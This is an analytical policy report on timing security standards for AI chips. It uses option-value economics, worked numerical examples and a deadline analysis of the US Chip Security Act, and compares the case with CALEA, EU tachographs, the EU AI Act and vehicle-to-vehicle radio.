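A regulator can standardize part of a chip design today or wait a year and do it with better information. It has to weigh the harm from setting a standard late against the harm from setting it early. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for land, factories and pollution, and much of what they found applies to AI chips.

### Option value

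Option value is the worth of being able to decide later with better information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The owner can build now or later but can never restore the land, and will know more about its value later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that amounts to

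option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

where E means the expected value. In the first term, the owner learns what each choice is worth and then takes the better one. In the second, the owner chooses now, using averages. The first term can't be smaller than the second, so option value is never negative.

Suppose a government could permanently require a circuit in AI chips. Tests over the next year will show whether the circuit's value after that year is 80 or −40, and both are equally likely. If the government commits now, it can expect 20 from the later years. If it waits, it will require the circuit only after a good result, so it can expect half of 80, or 40. The option value of waiting is the difference, 20. The government should therefore act now only if the circuit would provide more than 20 in value during the year of testing.

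Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that an irreversible step can still be right if its immediate benefits are large enough. The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. A firmware rule that vendors can easily change hardly meets the irreversibility condition.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies that can't recover the cost of a new factory. The right to build it later resembles a stock option, and a company gives up that right when it builds. Fisher showed that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is formally the same as Arrow and Fisher's.

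The effects of waiting can be irreversible too. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) noted that a power company can't recover what it spends on pollution filters, which is a reason to wait, but that greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, which is a reason to act sooner. Both reasons apply to a chip standard that needs new silicon.

In the basic version of Pindyck's model, the damage from pollution changes unpredictably, and a government should act only when the expected benefits are well above the cost. If the damage has no trend but varies by about 20% a year, and the government discounts the future at 4%, the benefits must be twice the cost. If it varies by 10% a year, they must be about 1.4 times the cost. These ratios don't apply to chips, but a chip regulator should also require a larger margin when uncertainty is greater.

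### Standardising before or after experiments

*Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994) compares two ways for users to reach a common standard. Two users face two technologies that look equally good, and they can learn how good each one is only by using it. They can agree on one immediately, which makes them compatible from the start but leaves the other untried. Or each can try a different one, and the user with the worse one can switch later.

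The second route may fail because each user has already invested in a technology. Suppose switching costs 12 and compatibility is worth 3 to each user. The user with the worse technology will switch only if the other is better by more than 9 (12 − 3). But a switch also gives the other user 3, so the pair gains if the difference is more than 6. If the difference is between 6 and 9, they stay incompatible even though a switch would make them better off as a pair. Users who foresee this will agree on a standard too early, so an early agreement doesn't prove that the industry chose well.

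Choi also derived when experimenting pays if each technology is equally likely to be good or bad:

gain from experimenting = −*c* − *δ*(1 + *ρ*)*c*/2 + *δ*(1 − *ρ*)(*g* − *s*)/4

Here *c* is the value of compatibility, *g* the difference between a good technology and a bad one, *s* the switching cost, *δ* the weight on the second period, and *ρ* the correlation between the two technologies. With *g* = 20, *s* = 12, *δ* = 0.9 and no correlation, experimenting gains 0.35 per user if compatibility is worth 1 but loses 1.1 if it is worth 2. Raising the correlation to 0.5 in the first case changes the gain to a loss of about 0.8.

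A regulator can use these results to design a trial. Two meters that rely on the same counters would probably fail together, so the regulator would learn more by testing one of them against a guarantee processor. It could also ask companies to promise in advance to adopt the winner, or pay them to switch. In the first example, a payment of 3 would make the user switch whenever the pair would gain from the switch.

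### When a government should back a standard

Cabral and Kretschmer advise a government that cares only about future users to wait and then help the standard that is behind. By their formulas, if 55% of buyers prefer the better standard and a lead of ten locks in the market, the better standard wins about 88% of the time without intervention. Halving the gap when one standard leads by six raises that to about 90%. Waiting to halve it until the lead is about to reach ten raises the figure to 93%, because a longer lead is better evidence of which standard buyers prefer. The improvement would be smaller for AI chips, since buyers' choices reveal little about security.

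How patient a government should be depends partly on how long the technology will last. Cabral and Kretschmer give digital audio tape as a case where a government might think mainly of current users, because other recording devices were likely to replace it soon. With AI chips, a government should be more patient about message formats than about circuits, since formats tend to last longer.

A government may also choose a standard unintentionally through its own purchases. In the late 1950s there were about a dozen designs for nuclear reactors. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, and by the time a civilian market emerged, light water had a decisive lead, although the economist Robin Cowan reports that people consider that design inferior. A large military order for AI chips with one attestation format could have a similar effect.

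### A worked example

The values in this example are illustrative, not estimates for real chips. There are 100 chips today, the number doubles every year, and nobody retires any. A regulator can fix a design now or in a year, and it counts benefits over four years. A chip with a sound design adds a benefit of 1 for each year it is in use. A design fixed now has a 60% chance of being sound, which rises to 90% after a year of research. An unsound design brings no benefit and subtracts 0.2 for every chip shipped with it.

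If the regulator acts now, there are 100 × (2^*t* − 1) chips with the feature after *t* years. Adding these up over four years gives 1,764 chip-years, from 1,500 new chips. If it waits, the total is 1,420 chip-years from 1,400 chips. The expected values are

acting now: 0.6 × 1,764 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 1,500 ≈ 938

waiting: 0.9 × 1,420 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,400 ≈ 1,250

Waiting is better because it makes the design 1.5 times as likely to be sound and gives up only about a fifth of the chip-years. Only 100 of the 1,500 new chips ship in the first year. Acting now would be better if today's design had more than about a 75% chance of being sound.

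The result also depends on how much the year of research raises the chance. If nobody does any research, the chance stays at 60% and waiting yields only 740. It has to rise to at least 72% for waiting to be worthwhile.

Slower growth favours acting now, because first-year chips then make up a larger share of the total. If companies added 100 chips a year instead of doubling the stock, acting now would yield 448, compared with 399 for waiting.

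### If the regulator can correct a mistake

Now suppose the regulator can replace a flawed standard after one year with the better design it would have had by waiting. Acting now then yields

0.6 × 1,764 + 0.4 × (1,250 − 20) ≈ 1,550

The 20 is the loss from the 100 flawed chips that shipped in the first year. A failed first attempt leaves the regulator only slightly worse off than waiting would have, while a successful one gains a year of use. Even if the regulator that waits can also replace a flawed design a year later, waiting yields only about 1,355. So in this example, waiting is better only when mistakes are hard to reverse.

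Acting now yields more than plain waiting if the replacement arrives within about 30 months. A new circuit takes 33 months on the middle design calendar, which is slightly too long, and acting now then yields about 1,184. Firmware can be replaced much faster, so on the same numbers it is better to act now on firmware and wait on new circuits.

### Reserving hardware now

The regulator could instead require reserved hardware, such as spare memory or protected counters, and specify its use after a year. Suppose this costs 0.02 per chip. If the hardware turns out to be adequate, the regulator can activate the feature in every chip shipped since the start, including the 100 from the first year. The result is

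0.9 × 1,720 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,500 − 0.02 × 1,500 ≈ 1,488

This is 238 more than waiting. If the hardware is inadequate, the regulator has to wait anyway and has spent 30 on circuits that nobody will use. Reserving hardware is therefore better than waiting if the hardware has more than about an 11% chance of being adequate.

Reserving hardware can be worthwhile even with such a low chance that it will be adequate, because the circuits are cheap. If they cost 0.18 per chip, reserving hardware would be no better than waiting, even if it were certain to be adequate. The 0.02 cost excludes any sales lost to buyers who distrust dormant circuits.

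### How soon the risks become acute

With a two-year horizon and no chance to replace a flawed standard, acting now is better than waiting a year, by about 116 to 76. Waiting uses up half the period and leaves the better design too little time to make up the loss. Waiting becomes better at a horizon of about 2.7 years.

| Choice | Value over four years | Value over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, no replacement | 938 | 116 |
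| Wait a year | 1,250 | 76 |
| Act now, replace a flawed standard after a year | 1,550 | 162 |
| Reserve adequate hardware, specify its use after a year | 1,488 | 158 |

A short horizon suits a regulator who expects AI to become dangerous within a couple of years and thinks a chip standard will matter mostly before then. Experts disagree widely about how soon this will happen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

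Other forecasts are much later. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). In the survey, this meant AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost.

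A regulator should probably shorten such forecasts somewhat. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts less. Even if general intelligence arrives late, serious harm could come sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a median probability of 62% that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

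Two people can disagree about dates and still choose the same policy. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives two forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Suppose the right horizon is two years if this happens and four if it doesn't. At 50%, acting now is better only if a year of use from a compliant chip is worth at least eight times as much with the two-year horizon as with the four-year one. At 20%, it has to be worth about 31 times as much. Someone who thinks the standard could help prevent a catastrophe in 2028 might easily accept either figure, while someone who mainly wants to catch smugglers probably wouldn't.

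The relevant measure may instead be the number of sound chips in use when the danger arrives. After two years, the expected number is 180 whether the regulator acts now (60% of 300) or waits (90% of 200). Acting now gives a higher expected number if the danger arrives before then, and waiting does if it arrives later.

The two-year column assumes that the standard takes effect immediately, which is realistic only for firmware and other software. A new circuit mandated in January 2027 would not arrive until after the two years had ended. A regulator who expects a crisis by 2028 should therefore focus on functions that existing chips can support, because rushing a new circuit would risk an early mistake with almost no chance of helping in time.

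### What the example leaves out

In the example, companies' actions don't affect the chance that the design is sound, but in practice they would. *Evolving Technologies and Standardization* (Cabral and Salant, 2007) argues that early standardisation weakens companies' incentive to do research, because each can benefit from the others' work, which favours waiting. But a company that dislikes the standard can make waiting less useful, for example by refusing to give testers its chips. If the chance of a sound design then rose only to 70%, waiting would yield about 910, less than acting now. The regulator could reduce this problem by announcing that it will adopt the existing design after a year unless the tests show that another is better.

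Buyers in the example can't go elsewhere. If acting now permanently drove away about 19% of the buyers who would have accepted a better standard a year later, that loss would cancel the advantage of acting now with quick replacement. Export rules already affect where people can buy chips. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays reports that NVIDIA stopped selling AI chips to China and, in late November, stopped shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Buyers there now have a reason to try other suppliers, whatever a chip standard requires. A location check that helped restore those sales might even bring some of them back.

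The example also assumes that research during the year of waiting can reveal what is wrong with a design. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how the answer changes when people can learn only by using a technology. The paper models AI adoption, but the reasoning also applies to a required chip feature. Suppose a feature brings a benefit of 1 per period and does damage of 2 if it is harmful, and the next period counts for 90% as much as this one. Without learning, a government should adopt the feature only if the chance of harm is below 50%. If use reveals the harm and the government can then withdraw the feature, it should adopt the feature whenever that chance is below about 66%.

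If the feature can't be withdrawn, it may be best to adopt it only partially at first. In Gans's model, when the chance of harm is 50%, the best starting point is half of full adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also favour gradual adoption, but in their model people learn about the risks over time no matter how widely they use the technology.

A regulator could take a partial step by piloting the design on some chips. In the four-year example, suppose a tenth of the first year's new chips carry today's design, and this teaches the regulator as much as a year of research would. The expected value is then about 1,270, slightly more than that of waiting. But *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, counts a pilot as valuable only if it improves what the company can do when it later decides. A regulator that intends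 to adopt the design whatever happens therefore gains little from a pilot.

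## Writing the dates into law and specifications

After deciding what to require now and what to leave for later, a regulator must set five dates for a chip rule: when the specification becomes stable, when the first compliant design tapes out, when compliant chips must go on sale, when exemptions for older chips end, and when officials review the rule. Legislators often specify only the sale date.

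Suppose an agency publishes the final specification for a new circuit in January 2028. On the middle design calendar, the first compliant chip tapes out in July 2029 and sells in volume from October 2030. The agency might let companies sell older designs until October 2031 and let owners keep using them after that. It has to specify which event ends each exemption, because a chip's manufacture, sale, export and use can be years apart.

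The best time for the first review is when the first chips reach the laboratory, which should be by early 2030. Tests at that stage could find faults before volume production. If officials wait until a year after sales begin, any fault they find will already be in a year's output.

### The Chip Security Act since May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. The bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. Within a year, the Secretary also had to assess stronger mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip is computing and to change how a smuggled chip works. Any that the Secretary found appropriate would become compulsory within two more years.

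In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which makes it easier to meet the requirement with an inspection or a guarded building instead of a function in the chip. An amendment filed in August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) also allowed a year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman found in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the second stage had also been delayed by then. The amendment Huizenga filed in June kept the longer deadlines and weakened some duties.

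| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | 180 days after enactment | 1 year | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Requirement to use them | Secretary "shall" impose it within 2 years of the assessment | "May" impose it within 2 years | "May" impose it within 2 years |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory from 180 days | Final rule must require them, within 1 year | Final rule may require them, within 1 year |

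Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines and thinks the Commerce Department should move much faster than the deadlines require. It could, because the deadlines allow it to finish early. But in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the work to need just ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million up to 2031. They would have to write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress.

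### Feasible on the day of enactment

Since its first version, the bill has limited the Secretary to requiring techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, so the longer Congress takes to pass it, the more techniques the Secretary can require. If the bill had passed in the summer of 2025, NVIDIA could have argued that it had no location software in service, but by November 2026 Fleet Intelligence was in wide use.

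The June text adds another limit. The committee version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but Huizenga's requires it only to the extent consistent with a report the Secretary must send Congress within 210 days. The report must recommend feasible, cost-effective mechanisms that detect smuggling and preserve American leadership in technology. If the Secretary recommends very little, the rule can't require much more. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage and other export powers hadn't solved the problem, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

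A company might not have to change its chips, because the bill also accepts company statements and periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner could hide any violations before the auditors arrived. The objection is fair, and the Secretary could address it by requiring random visits in the rule.

The bill sets no end date for exemptions. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. On the most natural reading, a chip already installed in Malaysia is exempt as long as it stays with its owner, although the Secretary could still check where it is and keep a record of it.

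### The bill's place in the defence package

Congress has passed a defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year for more than half a century, so legislators like to attach other measures to it. A July news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, *Tech* (2026), reported that the Chip Security Act was in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's remained stalled. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the chip measures.

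House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the Act in the final package. Senator Tim Scott's approval on 3 December was the last they needed, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so the calculations below use the dates in the June version, which may change.

### Which deadlines could reach new silicon

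The table assumes that the June text becomes law on 1 January 2027 and that the Secretary uses all the time allowed. The last three columns show when, under the middle design calendar, a change would reach chips sold in volume if engineers began work on it on the date in the first column.

| Date | Legal step | Firmware | Detail of a planned block | New block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2027 | Report names the mechanisms | November 2027 | April 2029 | April 2030 |
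| 28 September 2027 | Proposed rule | January 2028 | June 2029 | June 2030 |
| 1 January 2028 | Final rule and first requirement | May 2028 | October 2029 | October 2030 |
| 1 January 2029 | Assessment of stronger mechanisms | May 2029 | October 2030 | October 2031 |
| 1 January 2031 | Last date to require them | May 2031 | October 2032 | October 2033 |

The first requirement can only cover software, audits and other measures outside the chip. A firmware team that started from the July report would finish about a month early, but one that waited for the proposed rule would finish about four weeks late. The final rule and the requirement have the same deadline, so a company might receive the stable specification on the day it has to comply. The Secretary could avoid this by publishing the technical part of the rule with the July report.

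The stronger mechanisms have a better chance of being built into chips. Two years is enough to add fuses or protect a counter in a block that designers have already planned, but a new block takes 33 months, nine more than the bill allows. Publishing a draft specification nine months before the assessment is finished would close this gap, if companies trusted the draft enough to begin designing. Finishing the assessment early wouldn't, because the two years start when the Secretary completes it. A company that could meet the fast calendar of 19 months could wait for the assessment before starting.

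Lawyers might also disagree about what the two-year limit applies to. If the Secretary only has to issue the requirement by January 2031, it could take effect later, and the gap disappears. If the requirement has to be in force by then, it can't include most new circuits. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence that lets the Secretary set a later compliance date for changes to silicon.

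The June text's limits on kill switches and new location hardware also apply here, but a circuit that protects a key against tampering fits within them more easily. The original version had the same two-year period after the assessment, so it would have caused the same problem for new circuits a year earlier.

### Wiretapping and the 1995 cut-off

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a US law of October 1994, required telephone companies to set up their networks so that police with legal authority could easily tap them. As the chip proposals would, it made manufacturers add a function their customers hadn't asked for. Companies had four years to comply.

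Congress set different rules for older and newer equipment. The government was supposed to pay for changes to switches deployed by 1 January 1995, and Congress authorised $500 million for this. If the government didn't pay for a switch, it counted as compliant until the company replaced or substantially upgraded it. Companies generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment, unless the FCC found that compliance wasn't reasonably achievable.

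The cut-off came about ten weeks after the law passed, but the industry didn't publish a technical standard until December 1997. A company that bought a switch in 1996 therefore had to pay to adapt it to a specification that didn't exist at the time of purchase. A chip rule would be fairer if it exempted everything designed before the specification was stable.

The standard arrived only ten months before the deadline. The FBI said it left out functions that investigators needed, while privacy groups said it gave investigators too much. Under CALEA, the lack of a standard was no excuse for missing the deadline, but the FCC still moved the date from October 1998 to June 2000. In 1999, the FCC added some of the functions the FBI wanted. A court rejected part of that decision the following year, and companies eventually had until June 2002, 44 months after the original deadline, to provide the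 functions on the revised list.

CALEA's exemption worked better than its deadline. It spared companies from having to scrap old switches, and because most companies eventually upgraded their switches, the exempt equipment slowly disappeared. A similar exemption would work less well for AI chips, because owners replace a chip instead of upgrading it and may sell the old one.

### Dated retrofits in European lorries

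A tachograph records how long a lorry driver has been at the wheel, so that police can enforce rest periods. Some drivers falsify the record, for example by holding a magnet against the sensor that measures movement. The European Union's smart tachograph makes this harder by signing its records and exchanging encrypted messages with the sensor. It also records the lorry's position by satellite, and officers can check it by radio for signs of tampering as the lorry drives past.

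The EU's 2014 law on tachographs required new lorries to have the new device starting 36 months after the detailed technical rules came into force, rather than on a fixed date. The rules came into force in June 2016, so the requirement began in June 2019. If the rules had taken another year to finish, manufacturers would still have had three years to prepare.

A second version, which also records border crossings, became compulsory in new lorries in August 2023, two years after its technical rules came into force. This time the EU also set dates for replacing devices in lorries that travel between countries. Owners had until the end of 2024 to replace the oldest types and until August 2025 to replace the first smart version. Someone who bought a lorry in July 2023 might therefore have had to replace its tachograph within 25 months.

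The trigger protected manufacturers from a late specification but didn't cover delays to the satellite service. The second version was supposed to detect fake positions by checking a signature on signals from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. The signature service wasn't officially operational in August 2023, so the European Commission allowed a transitional model that worked without it. Galileo's operators declared the service ready in July 2025. A location rule for AI chips would similarly depend on trusted servers for the chips to reply to, so its countdown should start only when both the specification and the servers are ready.

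Retrofits were practical because a tachograph is a separate box in the cab, and approved workshops already have to inspect it every two years. A regulator could set similar dates for a security module on a server's circuit board. But a circuit inside the chip can't be swapped, so a retrofit deadline would mean retiring the whole chip by that date.

### The EU AI Act's missing standards

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The law came into force in August 2024, and most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were to follow a year later. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to work out the technical details. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows their standards.

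The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The committees missed that date, and the first draft went out for public comment only in October. In November the Commission proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were available. Even without that confirmation, the duties would start by final dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

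Legislators kept the final dates but dropped the trigger, mainly because companies wanted to know when the duties would begin. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied. Companies that had counted on a postponement therefore avoided the early spending of those that had prepared on time.

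The Commission gave missing standards as its main reason for the delay, and the dates support this. Other reasons were that some countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law, and that companies and several governments had been pressing for lighter rules. Companies could still prove compliance without the standards. The law also let the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies failed, but the Commission asked for more time instead.

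The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their designers later make significant changes. The 16-month postponement therefore exempts more systems, and many of them may stay exempt. Postponing a chip rule would likewise exempt every chip sold in the meantime.

### Why committees take so long

Most standards committees work by consensus, so a company with a competing design can hold up a decision. It has reason to do so if the winner will earn more from patents or can sell a finished product while rivals redesign theirs. Economists call this a war of attrition, because each side waits for the other to give up.

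In the simplest version, two companies back different designs. Winning is worth *v* more to each than losing, and each month of delay costs each of them *c*. If neither has an advantage, the average wait is

expected delay = *v* / (2*c*)

If winning is worth $100 million and delay costs $5 million a month, the committee takes ten months on average. Doubling the value of winning doubles the average delay. But *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe, 2012) showed that delay can help the better design win, because the company behind it may hold out longer.

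In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe tested the link between commercial interests and delay, using records from the Internet Engineering Task Force. The organisation became slower at producing standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the organisation published only for information, which gave companies much less to fight about. Committees with more commercial participants took longer over the standards but not over the informational documents. This makes it unlikely that general growth or more complex technology explains the whole slowdown. The result may not apply to AI chips, because a committee on them would have only a few powerful companies rather than the hundreds that competed over the internet.

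A regulator can shorten the wait by reducing what the winner gains, for example by requiring it to license its patents cheaply to everyone. It can also give companies more to lose from delay by announcing which specification it will adopt if the committee fails. Neither works on a company that wants no standard at all. Every month without a rule saves that company money, so it will hold out as long as the process allows.

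Companies that do want a standard may start selling before the committee has finished. The IEEE began work on a faster version of Wi-Fi, 802.11n, in 2003 and approved it in September 2009. The Wi-Fi Alliance had been certifying products based on a draft since June 2007. Buyers got the technology two years sooner, but the committee could no longer change the draft much without making those products incompatible. A draft standard for a chip circuit should therefore be stable in the parts that designers have to build into silicon, even if the message formats are still changing.

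### What NIST can finish, and when

NIST's speed depends mostly on how much of the technology already exists. Its guidelines on protecting firmware, which cover roots of trust and recovery from attacks, went from public draft in May 2017 to final version in May 2018. They mainly described methods that engineers already knew. By contrast, the first quantum-resistant standards took nearly eight years from the call for proposals.

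A specification for signed location replies looks more like the firmware guidelines, because companies already use the parts. One for a guarantee processor is closer to the quantum-resistant algorithms, because researchers still have to produce candidates for others to attack. If a law gives NIST 12 months for both, NIST will probably produce a useful document on location and a vague one on metering.

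NIST also published a security architecture for high-performance computing centres in February 2024 and a draft set of security controls for them in January 2025. Both mostly cover how operators should divide up a facility and control access to it, so they contain very little guidance for chip designers on which circuits to include.

The White House's more ambitious AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST, the Defense Department and intelligence agencies to work with industry on new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but it set no deadline. If Congress made a chip requirement depend on these standards without setting its own final date, companies could not tell which generation of chips the requirement would affect.

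### Fixed dates, triggers and incentives

| Form | Example | Main advantage | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | CALEA, the Chip Security Act | Everyone can plan for it | Buy old equipment early, or stay unready and ask for an extension |
| Date set by a finished specification | Smart tachograph | Designers always get enough time | Delay the specification, or declare an incomplete one finished |
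| Easier export licences | CNAS proposal | Companies have a reason to act early | Add the weakest feature that qualifies |
| Government or private purchasing | SL5 draft | Buyers can ask for features before a law exists | Certify one version and sell another |

A fixed date works only if companies believe the regulator will keep it. Suppose meeting the original date costs a company $100 million more than meeting a later one, and being unready would cost it $300 million in lost sales if the date holds. If the company thinks an extension is more than two-thirds likely, it will expect to save money by not preparing. If every company makes the same bet, the regulator has to choose between granting the extension and stopping most of the industry's sales. After CALEA and the AI Act, companies have good reason to expect an extension.

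The regulator can make the bet less attractive by letting prepared companies sell from the original date and charging the others a fee for each chip until they comply. At $500 a chip, a company that sold a million noncompliant chips would pay $500 million, more than it saved by not preparing. With a fee, the regulator also doesn't have to threaten a complete ban, which nobody would believe.

Buyers can exploit a fixed date too. American haulage companies bought lorries early to avoid the stricter emission standards of 2007. If manufacturers sell 10 million AI chips a year and buyers bring forward three months of orders, another 2.5 million chips without the required feature enter service. Phasing in the requirement reduces the rush. For example, the rule might require half of a company's sales to comply in the first year and all of them in the second.

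A triggered date gives companies a reason to delay the trigger. They often write the specification that will bind them, so they can postpone their own deadline by disagreeing with each other. Officials, by contrast, may be tempted to declare an unfinished document complete to show progress. A final date prevents endless delay, but only if designers know what they will have to build when it arrives. For a new block in chips sold from January 2031, the regulator would have to name the fallback specification by April 2028 on the middle calendar.

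Offering companies incentives avoids some of these arguments because companies can decline. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000, the seller's cost of capital is 10% a year, and a location feature gets an export licence approved 60 days sooner. The earlier approval saves the seller about $490 per chip, almost ten times the cost of a $50 feature. Huizenga's text could lead to such an incentive, since it calls for the Secretary to recommend looser export rules for chips that have security mechanisms.

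But an incentive rewards whatever the licence office can easily check. A company will choose the cheapest feature that qualifies, and it won't add the feature to chips it sells at home. It also has to believe that the faster licences will still be available when its chip ships 33 months later. The US government changed its export rules often in 2025 and 2026, so one administration's promise may not persuade a designer to give up chip space for the feature. A purchase contract is more reliable because it binds the buyer.

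Purchasing rules can discourage security fixes. US agencies generally have to buy encryption equipment that has passed NIST's test, and the certificate covers a particular version. If the manufacturer fixes a security flaw, the new version may need another approval, so some customers keep using the flawed version that is certified. A purchasing rule for AI chips should let vendors install urgent security updates first and have them tested afterwards.

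One rule can combine these forms. Congress could set a fixed date in 2028 for signed location replies, which need only software on chips with suitable keys. For a new security block, it could allow 33 months from NIST's final specification, with January 2031 as the latest date and a fallback named in April 2028. Companies that shipped the block early could get faster export licences until the deadline.

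## Recognising a mistimed standard and replacing it

The dates in a chip rule depend on forecasts, such as how soon a secure design will be ready and how many chips companies will sell before then. Officials can write these forecasts down when they set the dates and check them later, even though they can't see what would have happened with different dates. If an agency expected 60% of chips to comply after a year and only 30% do, it knows that something went wrong but still has to find the cause.

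### Signs that a date was wrong

| Sign | Date was probably | Data for AI chips | Who holds the data | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many waiver requests | Too early | Share of new chip models whose makers ask for an exemption | Bureau of Industry and Security | Waivers are easy to get |
| Chips comply on paper, but nobody uses the feature | Too early | Attestation checks per compliant chip | Vendors and cloud companies | Officials never ask for the reports |
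| A rival design improves faster | Too early | Attack-test results and costs for both designs | Test laboratories, NIST, researchers | The rival faced easier tests |
| Repeated security repairs | Too early | Urgent patches a year, and how many flaws need new silicon | Vendors, public vulnerability databases | More people are looking for flaws |
| Incompatible proprietary versions | Too late | Report formats a verifier has to support | Verification services, cloud companies | Customers need different things |
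| A growing exempt stock | Too late | Working chips without the feature | Vendors' sales records, cloud companies' inventories | The exemption is too generous |
| A rush of purchases before the deadline | Too late | Monthly orders for old and new designs | Vendors, chip factories, customs offices | Ordinary growth in demand |

The last column matters because none of these signs is reliable alone. When AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, sales rise by about 35% in an ordinary quarter, so a 35% rise just before a deadline is not evidence of a rush. A 70% rise followed by a fall would be.

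A feature can also go unused for reasons unrelated to timing. Since 2000, American televisions have had to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes. In a 2004 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, only about 15% of parents had used it, and many who had one didn't know it.

Most of the data in the table belongs to companies the rule would bind. NVIDIA knows how many chips Fleet Intelligence checks each day, but a regulator would have to ask. The rule should require quarterly counts, because otherwise a company that wants a later date could choose which figures to release.

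### Vehicle-to-vehicle radio, 1999 to 2026

Vehicle-to-vehicle radio lets a car broadcast its speed, position and braking to others about 300 metres away, even when the drivers can't see each other. In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum for it and for similar links to traffic signals. The technology was Dedicated Short Range Communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi.

Progress was slow, according to *Connected Vehicles* (2022), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The FCC adopted technical rules in 2003, but the transport industry couldn't use the band until it reached an agreement with satellite companies in 2008. A trial with 2,800 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, ran from 2012 to 2014 and went well. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that full deployment could prevent about half a million crashes and save more than 1,000 lives a year.

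In January 2017 NHTSA proposed that all new light vehicles carry DSRC or a radio that could communicate with it. It expected this to add 16 million equipped vehicles a year from 2023. But the FCC had already asked in 2013 whether Wi-Fi users could share DSRC's band, and a rival radio, C-V2X, emerged in 2017. C-V2X uses mobile-phone technology and can't communicate with DSRC.

In November 2020 the FCC gave 45 of the 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar uses, and decided that vehicle radio in the other 30 would have to switch to C-V2X. A court upheld the decision in 2022. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023, saying it couldn't reasonably revise the rule after these changes (Federal Register, 2023). The FCC issued the final technical rules for C-V2X a year later in *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024).

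Companies needed waivers to use the technology that the FCC had told them to adopt. These waivers were a sign that the technical rules were late, so an agency should look at what waiver applicants want as well as how many apply.

GAO collected these deployment figures:

| Place | Radio | Vehicles | Roadside units |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | DSRC | About 25,000 Cadillacs, built 2017–2019, plus trial vehicles | No national count; agencies in 38 states held licences in 2022 |
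| European Union | DSRC | More than 2 million Volkswagen Golfs by 2022 | About 2,300 |
| Japan | DSRC | About 240,000 by 2021 | Nearly 60,000 |
| China | C-V2X | On sale, with a target of half of new vehicles by 2025 | Nearly 7,000 |

The European figure is Volkswagen's own estimate and seems to assume steady sales of 500,000 a year. The comparison with Japan is only rough because its system differs from the American one, but the American number is still tiny. By March 2020 the federal government had spent about $804 million on research and testing, or roughly $32,000 for each Cadillac.

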